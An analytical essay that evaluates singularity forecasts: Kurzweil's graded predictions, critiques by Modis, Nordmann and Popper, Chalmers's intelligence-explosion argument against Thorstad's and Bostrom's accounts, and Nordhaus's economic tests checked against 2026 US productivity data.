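Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the predictions for 2009. Of 147 predictions, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 12 essentially correct predictions were only a few years from coming true, and he argued that he had specified decades rather than years.

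Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was not satisfied with the existing ratings. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people graded for him directly, and others did so through the volunteering website Youtopia. He later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

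| Grading | Statements | True or mostly true | In between or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009, nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The gap between 86 and 42 percent comes largely from wording. Kurzweil marked some predictions true that a volunteer would mark false after reading them in the ordinary way. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as true because people carried phones in shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also defended "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" by pointing out that makers of image sensors stacked their circuits, though he conceded that most other chips were still flat.

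Kurzweil's score also depends on how his predictions are split into statements. One grader pointed out that Kurzweil predicted both "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and local roads that would still be conventional. The grader marked the first statement false and the second true, so a failed prediction scored one out of two. Splitting can also lower his score, because if one technology fails to appear, every statement about its uses fails too. In the 2019 grading, the volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, and all five concerned virtual reality or artificial touch.

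Commenters on Armstrong's results suggested that some volunteers were unaware of products that existed. That could explain a difference of a few points, but not one of 44. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he predicts the right events but dates them about ten years too early. Anyone can test this by grading his predictions for 2019 again in 2029. The score will almost certainly improve somewhat, because many of the predictions are about inventions, and those that have come true by 2019 will still be true in 2029. The defenders' claim therefore requires most of the list to have come true by then.

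### What a record on gadgets is worth

These percentages don't show how hard the predictions were. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score and attributes it to Caplan's very conservative predictions and his habit of betting against people who make bad ones. The volunteers' best-rated statement for 2019 was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have done worse than Kurzweil, which is plausible, but he had no competing list of predictions to grade.

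Even if Kurzweil's predictions about consumer electronics scored well, that would be little evidence for his 2045 date. Someone who followed products in development closely would score well whether or not a singularity was coming, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Those products also had laboratory prototypes in 1999, while the billionfold increase in intelligence he predicts for 2045 has none.

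Only predictions that followed from Kurzweil's theory and that sceptics rejected at the time should count. In the 1980s he forecast that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. One commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that the software predictions for 2019, such as speech recognition and automatic translation, did far better than those about hardware and biology, although some came true only shortly before the deadline. This supports Kurzweil's judgement about AI and makes his 2029 date harder to dismiss. But it is a problem for his theory, because the law of accelerating returns should predict the price and power of hardware best.

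### Selected milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also claimed that acceleration began long before computers, with the first living cells. He plotted milestones of evolution and history on logarithmic scales, with the age of each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. The points fall close to a straight line that runs towards the present.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected many of the milestones himself, objected to this use of them in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). People choose milestones by judgement, and they know far more about recent events. Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and all of them showed acceleration. This rebuts the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but the lists could still share a bias towards the recent past.

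The design of the plot also guarantees part of the result. The gap after an event from a thousand years ago cannot be longer than a thousand years, because the next event must also have happened before the present. Any list that runs from billions of years ago to the last few decades must therefore show shrinking gaps.

Modis's second objection was that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve rather than an exponential, as with the number of fruit flies in a milk bottle. An S-curve lies only 10 percent below the matching exponential when it has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and 50 percent below at half its ceiling. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both shapes to thirteen sets of milestones. He preferred the S-curve and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum and would decline.

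Kurzweil had answered the general point in 2001. He argued that each method of computing follows an S-curve, but that a new method takes over as the old one levels off, which had already happened at least four times. Modis replied in effect that a chain of small S-curves can add up to one large S-curve. Both patterns are possible, and four past successions cannot show whether another will come in time. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a final ceiling. In 2001 he did not expect computing to come near it within this century, but by 2010 he expected it to get there late in the century.

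Modis's own forecast has not been clearly more accurate. Few people who followed AI in the early 2020s would say that change was slowing down, but that is only an impression. Testing the forecast would require an agreed list of new milestones.

### Nordmann's grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied that technology had accelerated at all. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers get better.

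Nordmann relied on one family's memories rather than measurements, and readers of the article quickly produced long lists of inventions since 1956. But his argument raises the question of which technologies the law covers, and Kurzweil's answer has changed. In 2001 he wrote that it "applies to all of technology". In 2010 he wrote that it does not apply to technologies that are not based on information, such as razors. The memories of Nordmann's grandmother do not contradict this narrower law, since it excludes cars and aeroplanes. Kurzweil also added a new prediction, that medicine would advance faster because genetics had turned it into an information technology. By Lakatos's standard, the change counts as progress only if that happens. Cheaper gene sequencing alone is not enough, since Kurzweil already had those figures.

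Nordmann also argued that Moore's law held partly because chip makers adopted it as their plan and spent heavily to meet it. Kurzweil had already replied to a similar suggestion from Randy Isaac of IBM, saying that computing had been getting cheaper since 1890, long before the industry had any such plan. That is a good reply about the past, but Nordmann's point still matters for the future, because a trend that depends on investment can end when the investment is no longer profitable.

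Nordmann's best example was the brain-computer interface. Users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they had ignored the intense concentration it required. The method did not match speech by 2020, but in 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported in *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* that a paralysed woman with implanted electrodes could produce 62 words a minute, somewhat under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The system read her attempts to speak, which removed much of the effort that Nordmann had considered the critical limit.

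### Trends and laws

Popper had described the logical problem with such extrapolations in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He distinguished scientific laws, which state what happens whenever certain conditions hold, from trends, which describe what has happened at a particular time and place. He argued that we can base predictions on laws but not on the mere existence of a trend, because a trend that has lasted for thousands of years may change within a decade. His example was population growth, the subject of the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues published three years later.

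By this definition, the "law" of accelerating returns is a trend with a proposed explanation. Popper thought that if we know which laws and conditions produce a trend, we can predict that it will last as long as the conditions do. He criticized people who forget that trends depend on such conditions.

For decades, chip engineers who shrank a transistor, for example, could also lower its voltage, so they could run it faster without more heat per square millimetre. Around 2005 they could no longer lower the voltage much, and clock speeds stopped rising while transistors continued to shrink. Someone who knew the mechanism had a reason to expect one of these trends to stop first, rather than both continuing as the curve alone would suggest.

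A trend can also be evidence when its mechanism is only partly known, provided that people have measured how often forecasts from such trends are wrong. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond forecast past prices for 53 technologies from earlier data alone and compared the forecasts with the actual prices. The errors grew in a regular way with the length of the forecast, so they could attach a margin of error to new forecasts. A record of this kind can support a price forecast for the next ten years, but a forecast from 2001 to 2045 covers a much longer period than most of the record.

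Kurzweil's forecast also depends on more than the price of computing. He called enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come mainly from scans of the brain. Today's leading AI systems came mostly from training large neural networks on text and other data, a possibility he mentioned but considered less compelling. He offered no trend for the last step, in which a machine at human level would "necessarily soar past it", and figures for computing per dollar cannot test that claim.

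## The undated argument for an intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level machines would lead to machines far beyond human level, a step Kurzweil had only asserted. He restated Good's 1965 argument as numbered premises, so that critics would have to say which one they reject, and gave no timeline more specific than "within centuries". Another philosopher, David Thorstad, replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the argument requires growth that nobody has given good reason to expect.

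### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. Greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI soon after.
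3. If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. All three premises are claims about the world, and only the step from them to the conclusion is a matter of logic.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
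|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI will come | AI systems match people at more and more kinds of work | Progress stops for many decades, or the brain turns out to use a process that machines cannot copy |
| Greater-than-human AI will follow | Systems that match the best people in a field keep improving | In field after field, systems stall at the level of the best people |
| Superintelligence will follow | Each generation of AI improves on the last by at least as large a percentage as before | The percentages shrink from one generation to the next |

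Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on very few planets, anyone who wonders about it will live on one of them, so our existence tells us little about how hard it was to evolve. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

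The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chess programs offer some support, because they kept getting stronger after one beat the world champion in 1997.

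Progress in AI since 2010 bears mainly on the first premise. Chalmers wrote that year that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Human-level AI on that timescale would be less surprising now, but someone who doubts the third premise could have expected the same progress.

### What counts as a defeater

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, and the machines themselves declining to build successors. Chalmers thought the most likely reason an explosion would not happen was a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

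The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that the clause excluded anything that might get in the way. He also complained that Chalmers would not define his levels of AI. The published paper defines them and explicitly rejects the broad reading of "defeater" that would make the conclusion almost trivial.

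The published definition is still unclear about shortages of resources. Chalmers counts them among the defeaters, but he concedes in a footnote that a shortage might instead mean that the capacity never existed. If greater-than-human machines failed to build better ones because they could not get enough electricity, a defender could blame a defeater, while a critic could say that the third premise was false. To make the argument testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which shortages count as defeaters.

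### The proportionality thesis

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. At that rate, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations.

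Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain in one generation might lead to only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains would never stop, but they would compound to only about 21 percent. The first generation's gain is the same in both cases, so observers would need to measure several generations to tell a hundredfold increase from a modest one.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also shows that the argument works without a single measure of intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, can improve itself and is linked to other abilities that people care about, such as doing science. This version is easier to test, because researchers can measure whether AIs that are better at programming build AIs that are better still, and whether scientific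 ability rises with programming ability.

His evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that Alan Turing had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. Thorstad also objects to equating intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's computers could not design anything themselves. Both objections are sound, so the example gives the thesis almost no direct support.

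A teacher in an audience at Berkeley used a parody to show that the argument's form alone establishes little. A "superteacher" who surpassed all others could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, because the limits of pupils' brains would soon reduce the gains. Chalmers repeated the parody in his reply and suggested that AI design might differ from teaching in this respect. Deciding whether it does requires measurements of returns, and neither argument includes any. Chalmers was disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his case might largely depend on it.

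Even if returns do diminish, he argued, machines only slightly more intelligent than people could still run far faster. A being that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second would be extraordinary even if it were no wiser than the physicists. But speed helps only with the thinking part of research, and the physicists also had to wait for factories to produce uranium and plutonium.

### Thorstad's objections

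Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the assumption about how much intelligence would grow afterwards. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. An explosion therefore requires very fast growth that lasts through several orders of magnitude.

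Thorstad's first point is that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. Someone who starts at 1 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 10 percent needs a ratio of only 9. The burden of proof therefore depends on the starting probability, which Thorstad does not calculate. He seems to start low because sustained fast growth is rare. It is rare partly because ideas run out, bottlenecks appear and resources are finite, which are his next three points. A reader who starts with a lower probability because such growth is rare, and then lowers it again by the full weight of each cause, counts some of the same evidence twice.

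The bottleneck objection comes from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If machines perform nine tenths of a process instantly but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations could plausibly be the slow part. The objection is a good argument against growth to infinity and against an explosion within days, but it is weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades, because research that runs ten times faster produces a century of progress in ten years.

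A similar question is how close physical limits are. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think human brains are close to that limit. Evidence that one technology is near its limit makes past growth less likely to continue smoothly, but it does not show that machine intelligence is near its own limit.

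### Research effort and Moore's law

Thorstad's best data concern his claim that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

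The most detailed study is by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an "effective" number rather than a headcount. It applies the method to computer chips, farming and medicine, and to data on individual firms.

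Moore's law is their clearest case. Chip density kept doubling on schedule, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, the effort needed for each doubling doubles every ten years. The same pattern appears across the economy, where the number of researchers grows by multiples while productivity growth rises and falls by small amounts (Conversable Economist, 2020).

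These findings are strong evidence of diminishing returns in the fields the economists studied. Guzey notes in an online commentary that the paper's main contribution comes from case studies of three narrow areas, none of which is AI research.

Diminishing returns also do not rule out an explosion. From 1971 to 2014, steady doubling every two years would have raised chip density about three-million-fold, while the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. Keeping that pace therefore required about 14 percent more research effort with each doubling, which firms supplied by hiring more researchers. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and each doubling had increased their useful work by more than 14 percent, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include falling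 research productivity.

The calculation favors the case for an explosion, because it assumes that programs can do all of chip research, including the experiments. But it shows that the disagreement is about whether better chips would add much to a machine's ability to do research. Thorstad needs to show that they would add little, which is the subject of his last objection.

### Better hardware and greater intelligence

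Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 to 114 billion. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

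This is a serious objection, but whether progress is linear depends on the unit. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, a logarithmic scale. A player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. A steady gain in Elo points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that switching to a logarithmic measure of intelligence can make an intelligence explosion disappear.

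An intelligence explosion depends on how much sooner the next improvement in AI arrives when current systems help with the research, which people can measure in months. Neither side can settle the question by choosing a convenient scale. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply metrics that show consistent exponential growth, and wrote in 2024 that no plausible ones had appeared. A metric of research output would answer him better than a metric of test scores.

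### Bostrom's version

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expressed the argument as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. If optimization power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*, then how intelligence grows depends entirely on recalcitrance.

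| Recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Hyperbolic |
| Stays constant | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Linear |

To illustrate the first case, Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant human effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software. This implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Once the system contributes its own effort, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times the starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

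Bostrom also gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts three as plausible developments: engineers could simplify the first brain emulation, train a system on more knowledge or run it on better hardware. But he denies that any of these would produce growth fast and lasting enough for an explosion. The entire Library of Congress, for example, is already available to humanity and has helped us only to a limited extent. He thinks two other suggestions, that a single software insight might be enough or that a system might suddenly become able to improve itself, merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

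Thorstad then disputes the equation's assumption that effort was constant, because doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, even for hardware. But he conflates the effort per *doubling*, which Bloom and colleagues measured, with the effort per *unit*, which is Bostrom's recalcitrance. The last doubling before 2014 added more than a million times as many transistors to a given area as the first one after 1971, so each added transistor took far less effort. With the corrected figures, Bostrom's equation still gives growth faster than exponential if intelligence rises in step with transistors.

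His more damaging correction is that nothing in the history of chips shows that intelligence has doubled every 18 months. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence has risen, and Bostrom's equation no longer produces an explosion. Moore's law is not evidence for one possibility over the other, because it does not measure intelligence.

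### The charge of faith

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord went further than Thorstad later did. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), they argued that believers have neither rationalist nor empiricist evidence and therefore hold their belief on faith. In the full paper, published in 2012 with Paul Bello, they argued instead that the arguments for a singularity fail to fit rationalist and empiricist patterns of argument, which could be true even if there is some evidence.

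The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fideism as the view that reason is unnecessary and inappropriate for justifying religious belief. Chalmers, by contrast, lists his premises, names the ways each could fail and says which failures he considers most likely. A commenter in the forum discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* noticed a tension in the charge of fideism, because the paper making it sets out to debunk arguments for the singularity, and a true fideist would not offer any.

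The paper objects that the first premise is not certain, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. If so, AI on ordinary computers would never reach the human level. That is possible, but it shows only that the premise is unproven. Judging an unproven premise likely is not necessarily an act of faith, just as a meteorologist can have good reasons for forecasting a 70 percent chance of rain.

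Selmer Bringsjord made a related argument that ordinary computers can never create a more powerful class of machine and so can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room within it for machines more intelligent than Einstein. He added that if the brain relies on natural processes that ordinary computers cannot reproduce, engineers might learn to use those processes too.

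Vinge replied more cheerfully to the charge of fideism. He thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics and planned experiments on future technology were rarely possible, so people should consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks. He did not mind if some of them were "somewhat fideistic", because entrepreneurs without any faith would produce fewer failures but also fewer inventions. This defends faith as a motive for inventing things, but gives outsiders no reason to believe the inventions will work.

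The charge fits particular people better than it fits the argument. Someone who reads Chalmers and becomes certain of superintelligence has gone beyond the evidence, and if they would stay certain after several generations of shrinking gains, their belief is a conviction. Chalmers himself put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", and called the case for an explosion "prima facie", meaning it holds until someone produces a good objection.

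### Who owes evidence

The argument has no deadline unless somebody builds human-level AI. Under the second and third premises, each further step should then follow within decades. If human-level AI arrived in 2040 and, without any war, ban or shortage, machines were still no better than people in 2140, the second premise would be false by any reasonable reading of "soon after". Earlier evidence could come from AI systems that do only part of the research. If each generation of these systems sped up work on the next by less than the one before, the third premise would lose support long before any machine reached the human level.

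Chalmers asks opponents to say where the argument fails and proponents to show that the obstacles will not arise. Thorstad has done what Chalmers asks of opponents. He concludes that substantial confidence in the hypothesis is inappropriate at this time, and the weakness of the Turing example and of Bostrom's history is enough to justify that conclusion. But he also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". To support that claim, he would need evidence that returns to AI research fall too fast to sustain an explosion, which data on chips, drugs and crops cannot provide.

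How much evidence a belief in a singularity needs also depends on what the belief is supposed to justify. Freezing one's brain in the hope of a digital afterlife, a decision Thorstad discusses, requires considerable confidence that a singularity will come soon enough. Chalmers, by contrast, argued that if there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it.

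## Nordhaus's economic tests

Thorstad asked his opponents for measurements that show sustained rapid growth. The Yale economist William Nordhaus had already proposed some in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He built a growth model in which a singularity can happen and worked out what national statistics would show beforehand. He changed some of the tests in a 2017 revision, and a journal published the paper in 2021. He defined a singularity as a time when the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year, and concluded that it was "not near".

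### The elasticity of substitution

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus argued that this need not affect the economy as a whole, because consumers also need physical goods such as food, and producers need labour, energy and materials as well as information. Cheap computing transforms the economy only if it can substitute for these other goods and inputs.

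The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace labor with computing as computing gets cheaper relative to wages. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so their spending on computing rises 19 percent relative to wages. If it is 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and that spending falls 13 percent. When the elasticity is above 1, the fast-improving input takes a growing share of spending and raises overall growth. When it is below 1, that input's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the slowly improving inputs limit overall growth.

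### Two routes to faster growth

On the demand side, consumers could shift their spending towards information goods as those goods become cheaper. Nordhaus imagines an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. If consumers readily substitute information for handicrafts, information comes to dominate their spending, and total consumption grows almost as fast as productivity in the information sector. If that productivity rises by 10 percent a year, consumption cannot grow faster than 10 percent, so this shift in spending cannot produce a singularity.

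Nordhaus tested whether consumer spending shifts toward the categories whose prices fall fastest, using US data on 89 categories since 1929. Overall, those categories lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Between 1990 and 2013 the estimated effect on growth was positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

On the supply side, capital replaces labour in production. Output *Y* depends on labour *L* and on capital *K*, multiplied by its quality *A*:

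growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

Here α is capital's share of income, assuming competitive markets. If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1 and labour no longer limits output. People invest part of the output in more capital, which produces still more output. Each unit of capital also produces more every year because its quality keeps improving, so the growth rate rises without limit.

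In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, the quality of capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200 percent a year by year 80, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

The wait is long because effective capital per worker must increase about 33,000-fold to raise capital's share of income from a third to 80 percent, the level at which growth in the simulation passes 20 percent a year.

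| Elasticity | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Rises towards 100 percent | Keeps accelerating |
| 1 | Constant, say one third | Steady 5 percent a year |
| 0.8 | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

In the table, labour stays constant and capital improves by 10 percent a year. If capital again starts with a third of income and the elasticity is 0.8, even unlimited free computing would raise output only about fivefold.

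Nordhaus's singularity differs from the other versions in two ways. First, his equations give a finite output at every date, so there is no finite-time singularity, and he chose the 20 percent threshold. Second, technology improves at a fixed 10 percent a year, so machines in the model replace workers but never speed up invention, the step Good's argument depends on.

### The six tests

The table gives the tests in the 2017 revision. The last column extends past trends to the year when growth would pass 20 percent.

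| What to measure | Prediction | US data | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014, depending on method | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100 percent | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
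| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Fell 0.2 percent a year in 2000–2012 | Negative | None |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising towards 100 percent | 4.6 percent in 1960, 10.1 percent in 2012 | Positive | Over a century away |
| Productivity outside the computer industry | Accelerating, if official figures miss progress in computing | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

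The first test is the most important but the least conclusive. Estimates of the elasticity in earlier studies range from 0.7 to about 1.25. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948 to 2014 is about 1.1 if he assumes that technical progress favours neither capital nor labour, and about 0.7 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. He also found that the elasticity for information capital was above 1 for most of the period since 1929, but the figure for computers from 2000 to 2015 was only 0.6.

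The fifth test is a weak pass for a similar reason. Software and research, classified in the statistics as intellectual property, account for the recent increase. Computers and other information equipment fell from 4.5 percent of private capital in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012.

Nordhaus designed the sixth test to answer Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics miss an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. If airlines, for example, buy computers that are far better than the statistics show, they will seem to get more output from the same inputs, so their measured productivity should jump. Nordhaus found rapid growth in computers and electronics, almost 8 percent a year, but no broad acceleration elsewhere.

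This check cannot detect improvements in what consumers buy directly, such as better phones. Nordhaus put consumer information technology at about 2.5 percent of GDP and supposed that the statistics understate its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. He calculated that measured national productivity growth would then be 0.025 points too low, but the correct figure is 0.25 points. An error of that size would matter for explaining the productivity slowdown, but it could not hide an acceleration toward 20 percent economic growth.

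The revision's first and sixth tests replaced two from the 2015 version. One was whether the price of capital goods would fall ever faster relative to wages, and the other was whether wage growth would accelerate. Both tests failed. Growth in real hourly pay across the economy slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent a year from 2000 to 2013.

Nordhaus concluded that four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous. The other two "barely" passed, and their trends were so slow that they would take about a century to reach the levels in his simulation.

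### The same measures in 2026

Nordhaus wanted his tests to serve as a "running scoreboard", and several readings have moved since his data ended.

Growth in US output per hour outside farming has risen from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This only brings growth back to about its average since 1947. Output per hour also differs from the measure Nordhaus used, which subtracts the contribution of extra capital. If a firm buys more machines for each worker, output per hour rises even if technology has not improved.

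Single quarters show very little. Annualized productivity growth was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 3.6 percent in the third. Revisions can be as large as the changes people want to explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with the new figure for the fourth quarter of 2025, that raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. The 3.6 percent figure may change as well, because three weeks after its release officials raised their estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, as RTTNews reported in *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

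Labour's share of output has fallen further, as the model predicts. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nordhaus broadly defines capital's share as everything that is not pay, which makes it 47 percent. If it rose by the 0.47 points a year he used, it would reach 80 percent in about 70 years, around 2096. That projected date has hardly changed, even though capital's share has continued to rise.

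A falling labour share has many possible causes, and the US decline began around 1980, long before modern AI. Part of capital's share also pays for replacing worn-out equipment, so firms that buy chips with short working lives can raise capital's share without increasing profits. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) lists how quickly equipment wears out among the questions that bear on Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's newer claim that AI will drive labour's share to zero.

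Wages do not fit the model, in which they accelerate along with output. Real hourly compensation rose by only 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Investment has changed the most, and it is the only measure with a fairly clear link to AI. HeadTopics (2026), a news site, reported in Japanese that US capital investment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 percent in the third quarter, its third consecutive quarter of double-digit growth, and that AI-related spending was a main reason for the upward revision to GDP. But Nordhaus's fifth test concerns the whole stock of capital, including houses and factories, which changes slowly. Spending on a new data centre also counts towards GDP during construction, whether or not the data centre ever raises productivity.

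Nobody has established what caused the recent productivity growth. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the strong figures for 2025 to heavy investment in AI. The two coincided, but productivity had last grown that fast in a quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. *Q2 Productivity and Costs Release* (2026), from Indeed Hiring Lab, reports signs of a lasting shift and gives three possible explanations: greater efficiency, workers moving to jobs that suit them better, and early effects of AI. The comparison period also begins three years before ChatGPT's release and includes the pandemic.

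In his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, even Kurzweil calls the lack of a marked rise in productivity a "puzzle" for the idea that technology is starting to destroy more jobs than it creates.

### Hanson's reading

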